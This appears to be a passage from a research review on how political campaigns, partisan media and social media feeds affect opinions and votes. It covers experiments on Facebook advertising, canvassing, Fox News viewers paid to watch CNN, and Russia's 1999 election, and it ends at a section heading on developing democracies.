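Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to test the effects of removing political advertisements. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. A second group on Facebook lost only advertisements that campaigns had targeted with their own data, and a control group kept its usual feed. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On Facebook, the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

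After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect on any of their nine main outcomes, which included political knowledge, polarisation, turnout and vote choice. The estimates for attitudes are precise. For example, the intervals for favourability towards Trump exclude effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

The estimate for votes is much less precise. On Facebook, seeing the advertisements gained a participant's own party 2.0 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Halving this gives a gain in vote share of 1.0 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.1. The paper describes the limit on effects on the Trump vote as 0.027 "percentage points", which makes the result sound far more precise than it is. This outcome is scored from −1 for a Biden vote to 1 for a Trump vote, so the limit is 2.7 net votes per 100 people.

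The result also leaves open whether the advertisements were worth the money. After subtracting the other party's advertisements, the average participant saw only about $1.39 worth of presidential advertising for their own side. The estimate is therefore 14 net votes per $1,000, with an interval from −1 to 30. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for television is about six votes per $1,000, so Facebook advertising could have been useless or a better buy than television.

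Few of these advertisements had much chance of converting anyone. Democrats saw mainly Democratic presidential advertisements and Republicans mainly Republican ones, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. About 46 percent of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, while only 26 percent tried to persuade. The experiment is therefore a good test of what campaigns were doing on Facebook, but it doesn't reliably measure how well they could have persuaded their opponents. The participants were also unusual, since only about 75,000 of the 14.6 million Facebook users Meta invited completed the first survey.

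Smaller digital experiments add little evidence about votes. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter randomly assigned Democratic-leaning Facebook and Instagram advertisements to Florida ZIP codes during the 2018 midterm elections. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and the estimated effects were very small. But Allcott and colleagues calculate that the standard error was about eight votes per 1,000 views, so the experiment could not have detected even an effect many times larger than any plausible one.

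### Why survey experiments give larger estimates

One advertisement in the 2016 survey experiments moved vote choice by 0.7 points. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimate for television implies about 0.01 points per advertisement, roughly one-sixtieth as much.

Some of this gap may be due to chance. The interval for the survey estimate of votes includes zero and overlaps heavily with the interval for Kalla and Broockman's pooled field estimate for mail, leaflets and advertising, which runs from −0.27 to 0.83 points. Only the effect on candidate ratings is clearly positive, and ratings move more easily than votes. The survey and field results therefore conflict less than they seem to when summarized as "a small effect" and "no effect".

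There is still good reason to expect survey experiments to give higher estimates, because respondents have little choice but to pay attention. In the 2016 experiments, between 92 and 95 percent of those assigned to watch a campaign advertisement later said they had seen one. By contrast, only 53 percent of Acronym's videos on Facebook played for even two seconds with at least half the video on screen, and people clicked on 1 percent of its promoted news stories.

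Survey experiments also measure opinions minutes after an advertisement ends, whereas voters may see the advertisement weeks before they vote. In a field experiment in Texas, most of the effect of a television campaign disappeared within a week or two. Aggarwal and colleagues add that survey respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

Suppose an advertisement raises support for Ortiz by 0.7 points among people who watch it in a survey. Online, her campaign reaches 60 percent of the voters on its list, half of them watch, and half of the effect fades before election day. Across the whole list, the gain is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.1 points. Measuring the effect on vote choice to within 0.1 points would take about 1.9 million voters in each group. An ordinary-sized field experiment would find no significant effect, even if the survey estimate were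 exactly right.

Another possible explanation is that survey respondents often watch one side's advertisement with no reply, while television viewers may see the rival's a few minutes later. This matters most for experiments on unfamiliar candidates or issues. It is a weaker explanation for the 2016 results, because Coppock and colleagues ran their experiments during the campaign, when respondents had been hearing from both sides for months. If competing advertisements had been suppressing the effects, the effects should have been larger outside the battleground states, where people see fewer advertisements, but they were not clearly larger there.

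### Advertising at full campaign scale

No study described here randomly assigned one candidate's entire advertising campaign and measured votes. Acronym's experiment comes closest in scale, but it measured only turnout, and Acronym was one advertiser among many. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* puts Acronym's share of Facebook spending on federal races at 0.68 percent. The Facebook and Instagram experiment removed both parties' advertisements, but participants could still see political advertising on television and elsewhere.

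Estimates for a whole campaign therefore depend on how the effects of many advertisements combine. The effects cannot add up at the rate the survey experiments suggest, because at 0.7 points each, the 45 advertisements that the average citizen saw for Obama would have gained him more than 30 points. In the television studies, each additional advertisement did about as much as the one before, at least over the range that campaigns normally buy. But this result is weak evidence about what would happen if a candidate stopped advertising while the other side continued, because major presidential candidates almost never do this.

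Real campaigns also tend to match each other's advertising. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2025), in *Understanding the Message(s)*, report that Kamala Harris and Donald Trump ran nearly the same volume of television advertising in 2024. When the volumes are that close, advertising may barely change the result, although either candidate might have lost votes by stopping alone.

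## Why do opinions on issues move more easily than votes for a party?

Campaign contact can change the vote on a ballot measure, in which people vote directly on a proposed law, by a few percentage points, but the same kinds of contact barely change votes for candidates in general elections. The most likely reason is that most voters choose a candidate by party label, so a new fact or a changed opinion on one issue seldom alters their choice. Even with party labels, voters are easier to persuade when they know little about a candidate.

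### Contests without a party label

Kalla and Broockman pooled experiments on ballot measures and primaries separately from those on general elections. Candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, so voters cannot use party labels to choose between them.

| Type of contest | Results pooled | Effect (percentage points of vote share) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot measures | 23 | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
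| Primaries | 7 | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| General elections, contact within two months | 29 | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |

The intervals for ballot measures and general elections do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less certain because the 23 ballot-measure results come from only five studies, and the pooled figure gives the smaller ones a good deal of weight. Weighting each result only by its precision gives about 1.9 points.

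The evidence from primaries is weaker. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as significant, but the interval around their estimate includes zero. Three of the seven results come from one study, with estimates of 18, 19 and 42 points, while the two most precise results are gains of 0.4 and 1.4 points. The best support comes from Working America's canvass in Philadelphia, which is not among the seven. Its 11-point gain was still about 9 points in the last week of the campaign, although the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

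Most of the precise evidence on ballot measures comes from *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton 2012). Rogers and Middleton worked with Defend Oregon, a political committee that mailed voting guides to most households in the state before the 2008 election. The guides recommended voting yes on four measures and no on eight. Defend Oregon wrote different versions for households it expected to be progressive, moderate or conservative, and the conservative version emphasised government waste and taxes. Rogers and Middleton randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive none, then compared the official vote counts.

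On ten of the twelve measures, the guides moved the margin 2.5 to 6 percentage points in the recommended direction, or about 1.3 to 3 points of vote share. One of these effects, on a measure about building permits, is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. The guides had no effect on the other two measures, but only a fifth of the targeted households received a guide that mentioned them. Turnout did not change, and on eleven of the measures neither did the share of voters who left the question blank, so the guides must have changed how people voted.

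The guides probably also changed what became law. A measure imposing minimum prison sentences lost by 2.2 points, and one restricting political use of public resources lost by 1.0. The guides lowered the margin by five or six points on each, so Rogers and Middleton conclude that both would have passed without them. This assumes that the guides worked equally well in the larger precincts, which the experiment left out. Among the precincts it included, the effect did not vary with size.

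These results do not show that Oregonians changed their opinions about prison sentences. Oregon votes by mail, so people could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them, and they may just have used its list of recommendations in place of the missing party label. If so, the results would still support the idea that labels matter, but the guides would be a poor example of persuasion by argument.

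Ballot measures also differ from general elections in other ways, such as how much voters have heard beforehand. Working America's North Carolina experiment offers a closer comparison, because its canvassers handed the same voters flyers about the governor's race, which had party labels, and about a state Supreme Court race, which had none. By Kalla and Broockman's conversion, the court flyer had an effect of about 9 points, with an interval from about 1 to 17, and the governor flyer had an effect of 3.7 points, with an interval that includes zero. These estimates are consistent with persuasion being easier without party labels, but they are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

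### How a party label limits persuasion

According to Kalla and Broockman, a message can change a vote by telling voters something new or by making them give more weight to something they already know. They argue that both become difficult near a general election.

New information about a candidate does little to change votes because voters can already infer most of it from the party label. A voter who knows that a candidate is a Democrat can guess her position on taxes, abortion and the minimum wage. Few voters disagree with their party on an important issue, because Americans' views on race and policy match their party more closely than they used to. Most people who call themselves independent lean towards one side.

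Reminding voters of an issue fails to change their votes for a similar reason. An advertisement about crime might make a voter think more about crime for a while, but the voter still knows each candidate's party, and the opposing campaign raises other issues.

This account fits two explanations of how voters behave. They may be loyal to their party and resist anything that counts against it, a view that its critics call "partisan intoxication". Or they may be trying to choose well, but already know so much about the candidates that one more fact changes little. Druckman notes that a failed message looks the same in both cases. To persuade loyal voters, a campaign has to change what they want from their choice, but to persuade well-informed ones, it only has to find something important that they don't know.

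### When information about a candidate still changes votes

The 2020 presidential election offered a way to test these explanations against each other, because voters knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Kalla described survey experiments in which he and Broockman tested hundreds of messages on nearly 100,000 people. They randomly assigned respondents to see messages for or against Biden, messages for or against Trump, or no message, and then asked how they would vote. If loyalty were the main obstacle, messages about the two men should have done about equally badly among the other party's supporters, whereas messages about Biden should have done better if the obstacle were what voters already knew.

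Messages about Biden moved the margin by about 4 points (roughly 2 points of vote share), compared with 1.5 points (roughly 0.75) for messages about Trump. Specific messages also persuaded more people than vague ones. The most effective pro-Biden message described his response to Ebola as vice president and his proposals for dealing with the coronavirus.

Republicans also moved towards Biden, and strong Republicans moved about as much as weak ones. This is hard to explain if partisans simply reject information that favours the other side. Kalla warned against treating the effects as forecasts, because respondents answered immediately after seeing the message. The comparison between the two candidates is more informative than the size of either effect.

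Broockman and Kalla repeated the test in August 2024, when Kamala Harris had just replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. *What's better than calling Trump weird?* reports a survey of more than 100,000 people who each watched either one of 76 advertisements or an unrelated one. Advertisements praising Harris won her votes. Attacks on Trump made a few of his supporters indifferent but did not win them over to Harris.

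The 2024 test is less informative than the 2020 one. All the 2024 advertisements about Harris were positive and all those about Trump were negative, so praise may have worked better than attack. The 2020 study avoided this problem by testing both kinds of message about both men. But Trump was the familiar candidate in both studies, and opinions of him may be unusually fixed for reasons other than familiarity. A race between two other candidates, one well known and one not, would be a better test.

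The 2024 survey also suggests that voters learn less from a party label than Kalla and Broockman's original account implied. The most effective advertisements mostly presented Harris as a typical Democrat who would protect Social Security and lower the cost of living. Voters could in principle have worked this out from her party, but in another survey, Broockman and Kalla found that half of swing-state voters did not know that she opposed cutting Social Security benefits.

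The information account therefore predicts the largest effects for candidates whom voters barely know, even when the ballot lists their party. This matches the television evidence: advertising helped candidates for state treasurer much more than candidates for president. It also suggests that a presidential race between two famous candidates is close to the hardest case for persuasion and a poor guide to elections in general.

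### Opinions move even on partisan issues

Opinions on issues that divide the parties are less fixed than votes, which suggests that party loyalty does not block persuasion altogether. In a field experiment in Miami, published by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues in 2016, about one in ten voters changed their attitudes towards transgender people and kept the new attitudes for three months. Canvassers talked to voters at home for about ten minutes, asking them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. Voters in the comparison group talked about recycling.

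*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by the same two researchers, reports three larger experiments involving 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, which concerned unauthorised immigrants, conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, exclusionary attitudes fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04.

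An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would correspond to about four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. This is smaller than the Miami result but much larger than the average effect of canvassing for a candidate near a general election. Arguments alone failed with the same audience and topic, which shows that the kind of conversation can also matter.

Survey experiments show that arguments, too, can persuade supporters of both parties. Druckman cites research by Coppock, who finds that persuasion often happens "in parallel": different groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a higher minimum wage, and an argument for it raises both figures by five points. The argument has persuaded people in both parties, but the gap between them is still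 40 points. Persistent disagreement between the parties is therefore poor evidence that their supporters ignore arguments.

A stricter test is to present an argument and also tell respondents that their own party's leader disagrees with it. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) did this with 48 messages on 24 policy issues, using the positions of Trump and Biden. The arguments worked about as well when respondents were told of their leader's opposing position as when they weren't. Learning the leader's position may still have had its own effect on their opinions, in the opposite direction from the argument.

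### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

A voter who changes their mind about the minimum wage may still vote as before, because the minimum wage is only one of many things that separate the candidates. Druckman describes a standard model in which a person's attitude is a weighted sum of separate judgements:

Attitude = v1 × w1 + v2 × w2 + …

Each v is a judgement on one consideration, each w is that consideration's importance, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose every judgement runs from −1, which favours Ortiz's opponent, to +1, which favours Ortiz, and a voter chooses Ortiz if the total is above zero. If the minimum wage has a weight of 0.05, a complete change of mind on it, from −1 to +1, raises the total by only 0.1. Voters whose total was −0.6 move to −0.5 and still vote for her opponent.

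Some voters resolve the conflict the other way, by changing their opinion to fit their vote. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about whether workers should be able to invest some of their Social Security contributions. Few voters switched to the candidate who shared their view, but many who learned their preferred candidate's position adopted it.

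A party might appear to lead its supporters when both are responding to the same events. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard reduced this problem in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021). They surveyed the same Danish voters five times, around two occasions when a party suddenly reversed its position on a welfare benefit. The party's supporters quickly moved towards the new position, including those who had previously opposed it.

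Field experiments also support this. Druckman quotes David Broockman and Daniel Butler's conclusion that politicians can shape public opinion "merely by announcing their positions". In Connecticut, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen voters with no registered party, urging them to join one so they could vote in the 2008 presidential primary. The letters appeared to strengthen recipients' attachment to a party, and there was some evidence that new members then adopted its positions (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2025, *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*).

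These obstacles can keep much of a shift in opinion from changing votes. Suppose a message persuades 10 voters in every 100 to support a higher minimum wage, which Ortiz favours and her opponent rejects.

- Five of the ten already planned to vote for Ortiz, so she gains nothing from them.
- Two of the other five never learn where the candidates stand on the issue.
- One learns that the opponent rejects the increase and goes back to agreeing with him.
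- The remaining two switch only if their totals were between −0.1 and 0. If her opponent's supporters are spread evenly between −1 and 0, one in ten of them is in that range.

Ortiz therefore gains 2 × 0.1, or 0.2 votes per 100 voters. A ten-point change in opinion has changed vote share by 0.2 percentage points, too little for an ordinary field experiment to detect.

If the minimum wage were on the ballot as a separate measure, the same ten conversions could produce a gain of ten points, because people would be voting on the issue itself. In a race between candidates without party labels, the gain would fall somewhere in between. Ortiz would gain one point if voters knew so little about the candidates that her opponent's supporters all had totals between −0.2 and 0, because half of the remaining two would then switch.

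These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the weight. Voters who care about one issue above all others might give it a weight of 0.5, and changing their minds about it would then be enough to change most of their votes. This may help explain why the mail about abortion rights in Oregon's 2008 Senate race won votes when most campaign mail does not.

### Party ties can change

People's attachment to their party can change over long periods, so the party label does not set a hard ceiling on persuasion. Coppock and colleagues tested standard campaign videos and mail in a series of survey and field experiments, and none moved party identification by a meaningful amount. But many people change their attachment in their twenties, and gradual shifts later in life can add up over decades. The best-known American example is white Southerners' move away from the Democratic Party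 after the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

Researchers can't randomly assign an event of that size, so Coppock, Green and Porter asked people to imagine one. In spring 2024, they gave respondents scenarios that were disastrous for one party or very flattering to the other. In one, Trump wins the election, withdraws support for Ukraine and lets Russia invade Poland. Respondents said which party they would identify with if their scenario happened. Twelve percent of partisans imagined switching sides when the scenario favoured the other party, compared with 5 percent when it described the status quo.

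People may be wrong about how they would react to new information, but in one earlier study their guesses were close to the measured effects. Respondents imagined learning that a state senator had blocked a bill to protect staff who reported sexual misconduct. Among Democrats, their guesses implied that support would fall by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, and support fell by 0.95 points in an experiment that gave people the information. For Republicans, the figures were 0.30 and 0.37.

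The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, also appears to have led some Republicans to stop identifying with their party. Estimates of the fall in Republican identification ranged from about two percentage points, based on how people described themselves on Twitter, to ten points in a survey.

Merely thinking about a catastrophe did not have this effect. When Coppock and colleagues asked respondents about their actual party after the scenarios, the average change was almost exactly zero. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to help people connect the scenarios to possible futures, but party identification still did not change.

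## What happens when people hear only one side?

Most voters in the campaign experiments were already hearing from both parties, so those experiments measure the effect of one more message. People who have heard mostly one side change some of their opinions when they hear the other, but effects on their votes are harder to find. The largest estimate comes from Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, where access to the only national television channel outside government control appears to have reduced the government party's vote share by about nine percentage points.

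### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard model of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes someone's opinion only if the person receives it, meaning that they come across it and take it in, and then accepts it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

The two probabilities often move in opposite directions. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but know enough to reject the ones that conflict with their values. People who ignore politics might be easy to convince, but they seldom hear the argument. The model therefore often predicts the most change among people who pay moderate attention to politics.

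Suppose Ortiz campaigns while her opponent stays silent, and 300 voters currently prefer the opponent.

| Attention to politics | Voters | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Switch to Ortiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Medium | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| High | 100 | 80% | 5% | 4 |

Ortiz converts 30 of the 300. If another 300 voters supported her from the start, her share rises from 50 to 55 percent.

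Now suppose the opponent runs an equally good campaign aimed at her 300 supporters. He converts 30 of them, and the race is tied again. Sixty of the 600 voters have switched, but the polls show no change, and an observer might conclude that neither campaign works. If only one side had campaigned, the other would have lost five percentage points.

Opposing pressures can also cancel out within one person. In Zaller's account, people hold considerations on both sides of a question and answer survey questions based on whichever come to mind. Someone who gives the same answer all year may have absorbed many arguments for each side.

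Zaller's best-known evidence is American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when leaders of both parties mostly backed the war, liberals who followed politics supported it more than liberals who did not. By 1970 many prominent liberals opposed the war, and the most attentive liberals had turned against it. The model predicts this pattern if attentive people receive more of their leaders' arguments. But attentive people also differ in education and income, and six years of war could have changed minds regardless of what politicians said.

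### When the rival argument arrives later

Experimenters can control who hears which argument and when. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that make some considerations seem more important than others. In one experiment, published in 2007, they asked participants whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some participants read about free speech, some about public safety, and some about both.

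Chong and Druckman found that competition between two opposed frames made people compare the arguments and favour the one they thought stronger, so the frames did not simply cancel out. In Druckman's summary, the public safety frame still moved opinion when it came from a credible source and the free speech frame did not. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people read it. A reply therefore protects the audience only if it is about as good as the argument it answers.

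In two further experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman separated the rival frames by days or weeks. Frames that people read together cancelled each other out, as before. When there was a gap, most people gave more weight to the frame they had read last, because the effect of the first had faded. But people who thought carefully about the issue at the start gave more weight to the frame they had read first.

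The participants in those experiments did not choose what to read in the meantime. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let people choose their own articles about health care policy and got a very different result. People who first read that universal health care would reduce inequality then chose articles that made the same point, and they rejected later arguments about its cost. The first frame had as lasting an effect as one that the researchers repeated several times. So a speaker who reaches people first may not need to silence the other side for long if those people then choose their own reading.

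These experiments tested opinions on policies, where people had no party label to rely on, so they provide little evidence about how a late reply affects votes for a candidate.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Regular viewers of a partisan television channel offer a more realistic test because they have spent years hearing mostly one side. Before the 2020 election, Broockman and Kalla studied what happened when regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News switched to the more liberal CNN (*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*).

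The two researchers describe the design in an interview, Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little of the liberal channels CNN and MSNBC. They invited these households to take paid surveys and kept the people who said they would watch a different channel for money. They offered a randomly chosen group of these people $15 for each hour of CNN they watched in the evenings, for four weeks. The control group was not paid to watch anything. To collect the money, participants had to answer questions about the programmes, and they got an average of 12.4 out of 15 right.

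Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives and had been watching about 14 hours of Fox News a week. About 40 percent were in the paid group, which averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week in September 2020.

Three days after the payments stopped, the paid group was more supportive of voting by mail. It was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots or that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against Covid at its rallies. It rated Trump three scale points lower. It was also more doubtful, by 0.20 standard deviations, that Fox News would discuss something bad Trump had done.

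But attitudes to race, policing and climate change barely changed, and trust in Biden and opinions of CNN did not improve. Broockman and Kalla also found no effect on how people voted in November, although an experiment of this size could easily miss one. If nine in ten participants would have voted for Trump anyway, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of more than four percentage points. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect of one point.

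Once the payments ended, most participants went back to Fox News. After two months, according to Lempinen, they had returned almost completely to their old viewing habits and opinions.

In Zaller's terms, the payments raised the probability of receiving CNN's messages from almost zero to almost one, and the probability of accepting them was well above zero. That acceptance is surprising in such a partisan audience, which had heard Trump attack CNN for years. Broockman and Kalla attribute it to each channel leaving out news that hurts its own side. Fox told its viewers little about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere, and CNN gave little attention to the agreements that Trump's government had helped to arrange between Israel and two Arab states. Participants were therefore learning new facts rather than hearing familiar arguments again.

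Some similar experiments have had different results. Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Republicans on Twitter to follow an account that shared liberal messages, and the Republicans' views became more conservative. Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from the other side and found no effect on their political opinions. Druckman suggests the amount of material may explain Bail's result, because participants in that experiment received 24 messages a day from opponents. The CNN viewers, by contrast, chose their own hours and watched complete programmes.

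Few Americans have media diets as one-sided as these participants had. In *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (2025), Broockman and Kalla estimate that about one in seven Americans watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month. Relatively few viewers who share their channel's politics also watch a channel from the other side. But weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party make up more than half of the audience, so partisan channels reach people they might persuade.

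### Partisan television and American votes

Researchers have studied the effects of years of viewing by comparing places that gained access to a channel with places that did not, because month-long experiments can't measure those effects.

Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and by November 2000 about a fifth of American towns had it on cable. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared election results in 9,256 towns, some with Fox News and some without. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had Fox News than in those that didn't.

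DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate a persuasion rate of between 3 and 28 percent, depending on who counts as a viewer. Suppose a channel raises the Republican vote share by 0.5 percentage points in a town where half the people would have voted Republican anyway. If only the 4 percent who watch regularly count as viewers, the persuasion rate is 0.005 / (0.04 × 0.5), or 25 percent. If the 35 percent who ever watch the channel all count, it is about 3 percent.

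The main objection is that cable companies did not choose towns at random. They may have added Fox News where they expected conservative customers, and such towns may have been moving towards the Republicans already. DellaVigna and Kaplan controlled for the towns' demographics and cable systems. They also found that the towns that later got Fox News had not moved towards the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, before the channel existed.

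Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) avoided the problem in another way. People watch a channel more if it has a low number on the cable dial, and that number has little to do with local politics. They estimated that where a lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to false news, lists this among several results that agree with DellaVigna and Kaplan's.

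The estimate is very large for so little viewing. At the same rate, the 5.8 hours a week that participants spent watching CNN would have moved their votes by about 42 points. The comparison is unfair in some ways. Channel positions affect viewing for years and may matter most for casual viewers, while the CNN experiment lasted four weeks and involved committed conservatives. Still, either the effect of each extra minute must shrink quickly, or the estimate must also reflect something else about the places where Fox News had a low channel number.

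Fox News seems to have had clearer effects inside the Republican Party. *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements* (Li and Martin, 2025) uses the same channel positions and finds that exposure to Fox News raised donations and primary votes for candidates of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009. Exposure did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's first rallies. The effect on primary votes fits the evidence that votes are easier to change in primaries than in general elections.

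### Russia's independent channel in 1999

Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) studied an election in which many voters had almost no access to the other side on television. Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, the main state-controlled channels promoted Unity, a party the government's allies had founded about three months earlier. NTV, a private channel, supported some of the opposition. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV, and who could receive it depended largely on where old transmitters stood.

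The three economists compared areas with and without the signal and estimated that access to NTV lowered Unity's vote share by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined share of the main opposition parties by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey gives a persuasion rate of 7.7 percent for opposition votes, compared with 11.6 percent for Fox News in DellaVigna and Kaplan's study. Despite the lower persuasion rate, the effect on the result was far larger in Russia because nearly half the population watched NTV, while few people watched Fox News in 2000.

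Areas with good reception might have differed politically from areas without it, since they tended to be more urban. The economists controlled for many local characteristics. They also found in survey data that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. Accounting for earlier plans strengthens the evidence, but people choose what to watch, and those who were already drifting away from the government may have turned to NTV for that reason.

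Unity was also an unusually easy target because it was a new party with no record and no loyal voters. Its newness may explain the Russian result as much as the one-sided television does, and an established party would probably have lost less.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how much one-sided television helped Unity, which won 23.3 percent of the national vote. If three-quarters of voters could receive NTV and the channel lowered Unity's share among them by 8.9 points, Unity won about 30 percent where people could not receive NTV and 21 percent where they could. State television therefore made Unity much stronger in places without NTV, but about seven in ten voters there still chose someone else.

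### Social media feeds and the people in them

Social media companies decide what appears in a person's feed, and no campaign has that kind of control. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that most experiments that switched off an account or reordered a feed changed people's political knowledge more than their political opinions.

Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did change users' attitudes. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users somewhat more conservative on current political issues but did not change their party attachments. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, perhaps because users kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. Tiziano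 Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile partisan posts up or down in users' feeds for ten days during the 2024 campaign, which changed feelings towards the other party by about two scale points.

Chmel and colleagues changed whom people followed without changing the algorithms. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and, from August to December 2024, encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. One set of creators posted mainly about politics, and another posted mostly about other topics but occasionally mentioned policy. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics. The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks, worth $20, about the non-political parts of the videos.

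People in the quiz groups watched roughly 11 to 15 more videos from each creator than the control group did. Compared with the group following non-political creators, people following either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left in their policy views. They also gave about ten percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes. People who followed the mainly political creators were several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Harris. Text messages and emails on similar themes generally had smaller effects.

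The effect on votes is much larger than the average for canvassing, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. Participants reported their own votes, and part of the gap arose because the group following non-political creators became more conservative. The researchers think this was because the quizzes led those participants to spend more time on social media when much of its content leaned right. The researchers also used one-sided statistical tests for effects in the direction they had predicted, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant. Because participants were paid to watch, the experiment shows how creators can affect an attentive audience, but not how many people would follow them unpaid.

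### Campaign experiments on voters who have heard both sides

Random assignment stops a rival campaign's replies from hiding the effect of a message, but the replies can still affect how much more the message can change people's minds. By the time a canvasser knocks, the treatment and control groups have both heard months of argument from both parties.

Political scientists call exposure to an argument before an experiment begins "pretreatment." Druckman and Thomas Leeper found an example in an experiment on a publicly funded casino, where neither arguments about its economic benefits nor arguments about gambling addiction had any effect. The participants had already heard the economic case and formed strong opinions in favour, so repeating it added nothing and the opposing case came too late. Someone who saw only the experiment would have concluded that arguments about casinos don't persuade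 people, even though the economic argument had already persuaded the participants.

A simple version of Zaller's model shows how much an experiment can understate a campaign's effect. Suppose a voter has accepted ten considerations in favour of Ortiz and ten against, and the chance that she votes for Ortiz equals the share that are favourable. One more favourable consideration raises that chance from 50 percent to 11/21, or 52.4 percent, and an experiment on one extra message would measure this gain of 2.4 points. If Ortiz's side had never reached the voter, the chance would be zero. Ortiz's whole campaign therefore raises it by 50 points, about twenty times the gain measured in the experiment.

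Real voters have party loyalties and experiences that don't come from campaigns, so the true ratio is surely smaller. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) cite pretreatment as one reason to expect large effects from the first exposure to partisan media and little from later ones. They also conclude that measuring how repeated exposures combine would take an unrealistic number of participants, so experiments may never determine the size of the gap.

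Pretreatment could explain much of what the canvassing experiments found. Kalla and Broockman checked whether voters had already received a persuasive visit, but that doesn't rule pretreatment out, because voters could have heard the same arguments on television. Pretreatment can't explain everything, though, because the viewers who switched to CNN learned things they had not heard before and thought less of Trump, yet there is no sign that they voted differently.

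Small effects in campaign experiments are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if one actor controlled most of what people hear, such as a government that owned the broadcasters or a company that decided what a widely used chatbot argued. Such an actor would change the whole balance of arguments, while the experiments change only one message. Russia is the closest case here, and the nine-point shift there is many times larger than any effect in the pooled American experiments.

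Breaking that kind of control may also take more than making the other side available. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. When Chen and Yang also paid some students to read the *New York Times* for a few months, those students became more critical of the government. Unlike the Fox News viewers, they kept reading after the payments stopped.

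## Does new information change votes in developing democracies?

Telling voters how their politicians have performed has changed few votes in most experiments in Africa and Latin America, although party ties there are often weak and voters know little about the people who govern them. The best evidence comes from six coordinated experiments in five countries, which found an average effect close to zero. Effects have been larger where many people in the same town could get the same news through local radio or social media.

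### Why information should matter more

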